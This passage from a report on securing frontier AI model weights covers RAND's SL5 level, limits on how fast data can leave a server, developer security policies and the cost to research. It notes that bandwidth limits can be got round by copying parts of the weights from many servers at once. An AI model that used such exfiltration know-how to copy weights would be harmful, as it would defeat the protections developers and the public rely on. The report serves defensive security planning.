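| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

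Limits on how fast data can leave a server make larger weights take longer to steal. If the hardware let out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 180 days. By then, open-weight models might have caught up with a model of that quality. The same limit would still allow some 25,000 tokens a second, enough for about 500 users at 50 tokens a second each. But a thief who controlled 100 such servers could copy a different part of the file from each and finish in under two days. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate use.

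RAND concluded in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and that some of the work needed might take years. Developers would have to rethink how they build data centres and would probably need help from national security agencies. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force that aimed to make SL5 available to American AI companies within three years, by around mid-2028. The task force has more than 50 participants, including chip suppliers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrates on work that developers must plan years ahead, such as construction and buying hardware.

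Developers' public plans fall short of SL5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, promises to maintain or improve the company's existing ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and does not imply that the company meets RAND's SL3. The policy recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace a large team of top AI researchers, or the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

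### Why a short shelf life does not justify delay

Buildings, hardware and procedures that take three years to put in place can be useful even for protecting weights that lose most of their commercial advantage in six months, because developers keep producing new ones. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026. At that pace, a developer would release about 22 models in three years, and the finished defences could protect every later model.

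Suppose the finished defences reduce the chance of a theft from 10 per cent a year to 2 per cent. If the developer starts a year late, its chance of losing its newest model during the year it waits is 8 percentage points higher. A short shelf life makes each theft less harmful, but there is always a new model to steal. Delay will also do more harm if later models are more dangerous than today's.

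Improving security after a theft is, in one respect, more useful for AI weights than for weapon designs. A fighter's drawings stolen in 2027 may still be useful in the 2040s, and better security in 2029 cannot get them back. A model stolen in 2027 would probably give little commercial advantage by 2029, and better security would then protect the newer, more valuable models. A developer that has been careless therefore still has good reason to improve its security.

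### The cost to research

The case against tight security is that it slows research every day, while the theft it is meant to prevent may never happen or may gain a rival only a few months. Researchers who cannot easily inspect a model's weights may take longer to test ideas. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some wanted the number of people with authorised access cut to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A few doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. If they are right, much of the spending on SL5 would be wasted.

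Competition strengthens this argument. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In an earlier version of its policy, the company promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

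Whether security measures are worth having depends on how much they slow research. If they make it 10 per cent slower, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would give a rival six months of progress, the measures would have to reduce the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points to prevent as much loss, on average, as they cause. If they slowed research by only 2 per cent, a reduction of 4 points would be enough. Nobody has published reliable figures for either the slowdown or the reduction in risk, which helps explain why informed people still disagree.

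This calculation counts only the developer's position in the race. A criminal who steals a model to break into hospitals may not affect that race, and the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm. A developer that considers only its own losses will tend to spend too little on security. A former member of Anthropic's security team, in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, named an "incentive problem" as one reason doing so is so difficult. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that if Anthropic's recommendations describe what would keep the whole industry safe, anything less from Anthropic is presumably insufficient. That is a fair criticism of the level of protection, but it does not address Anthropic's worry about less careful competitors. Public funding or rules that apply to every developer would address that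 worry more directly. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

Developers can also make security less burdensome. RAND suggests that researchers work through restricted software, which lets them run many experiments on the weights without being able to copy them. A developer could reserve the most inconvenient measures for its newest and unreleased models, and relax them for an old model once anyone can download another model with the same dangerous abilities, provided that the old model's weights do not reveal methods the developer still uses.
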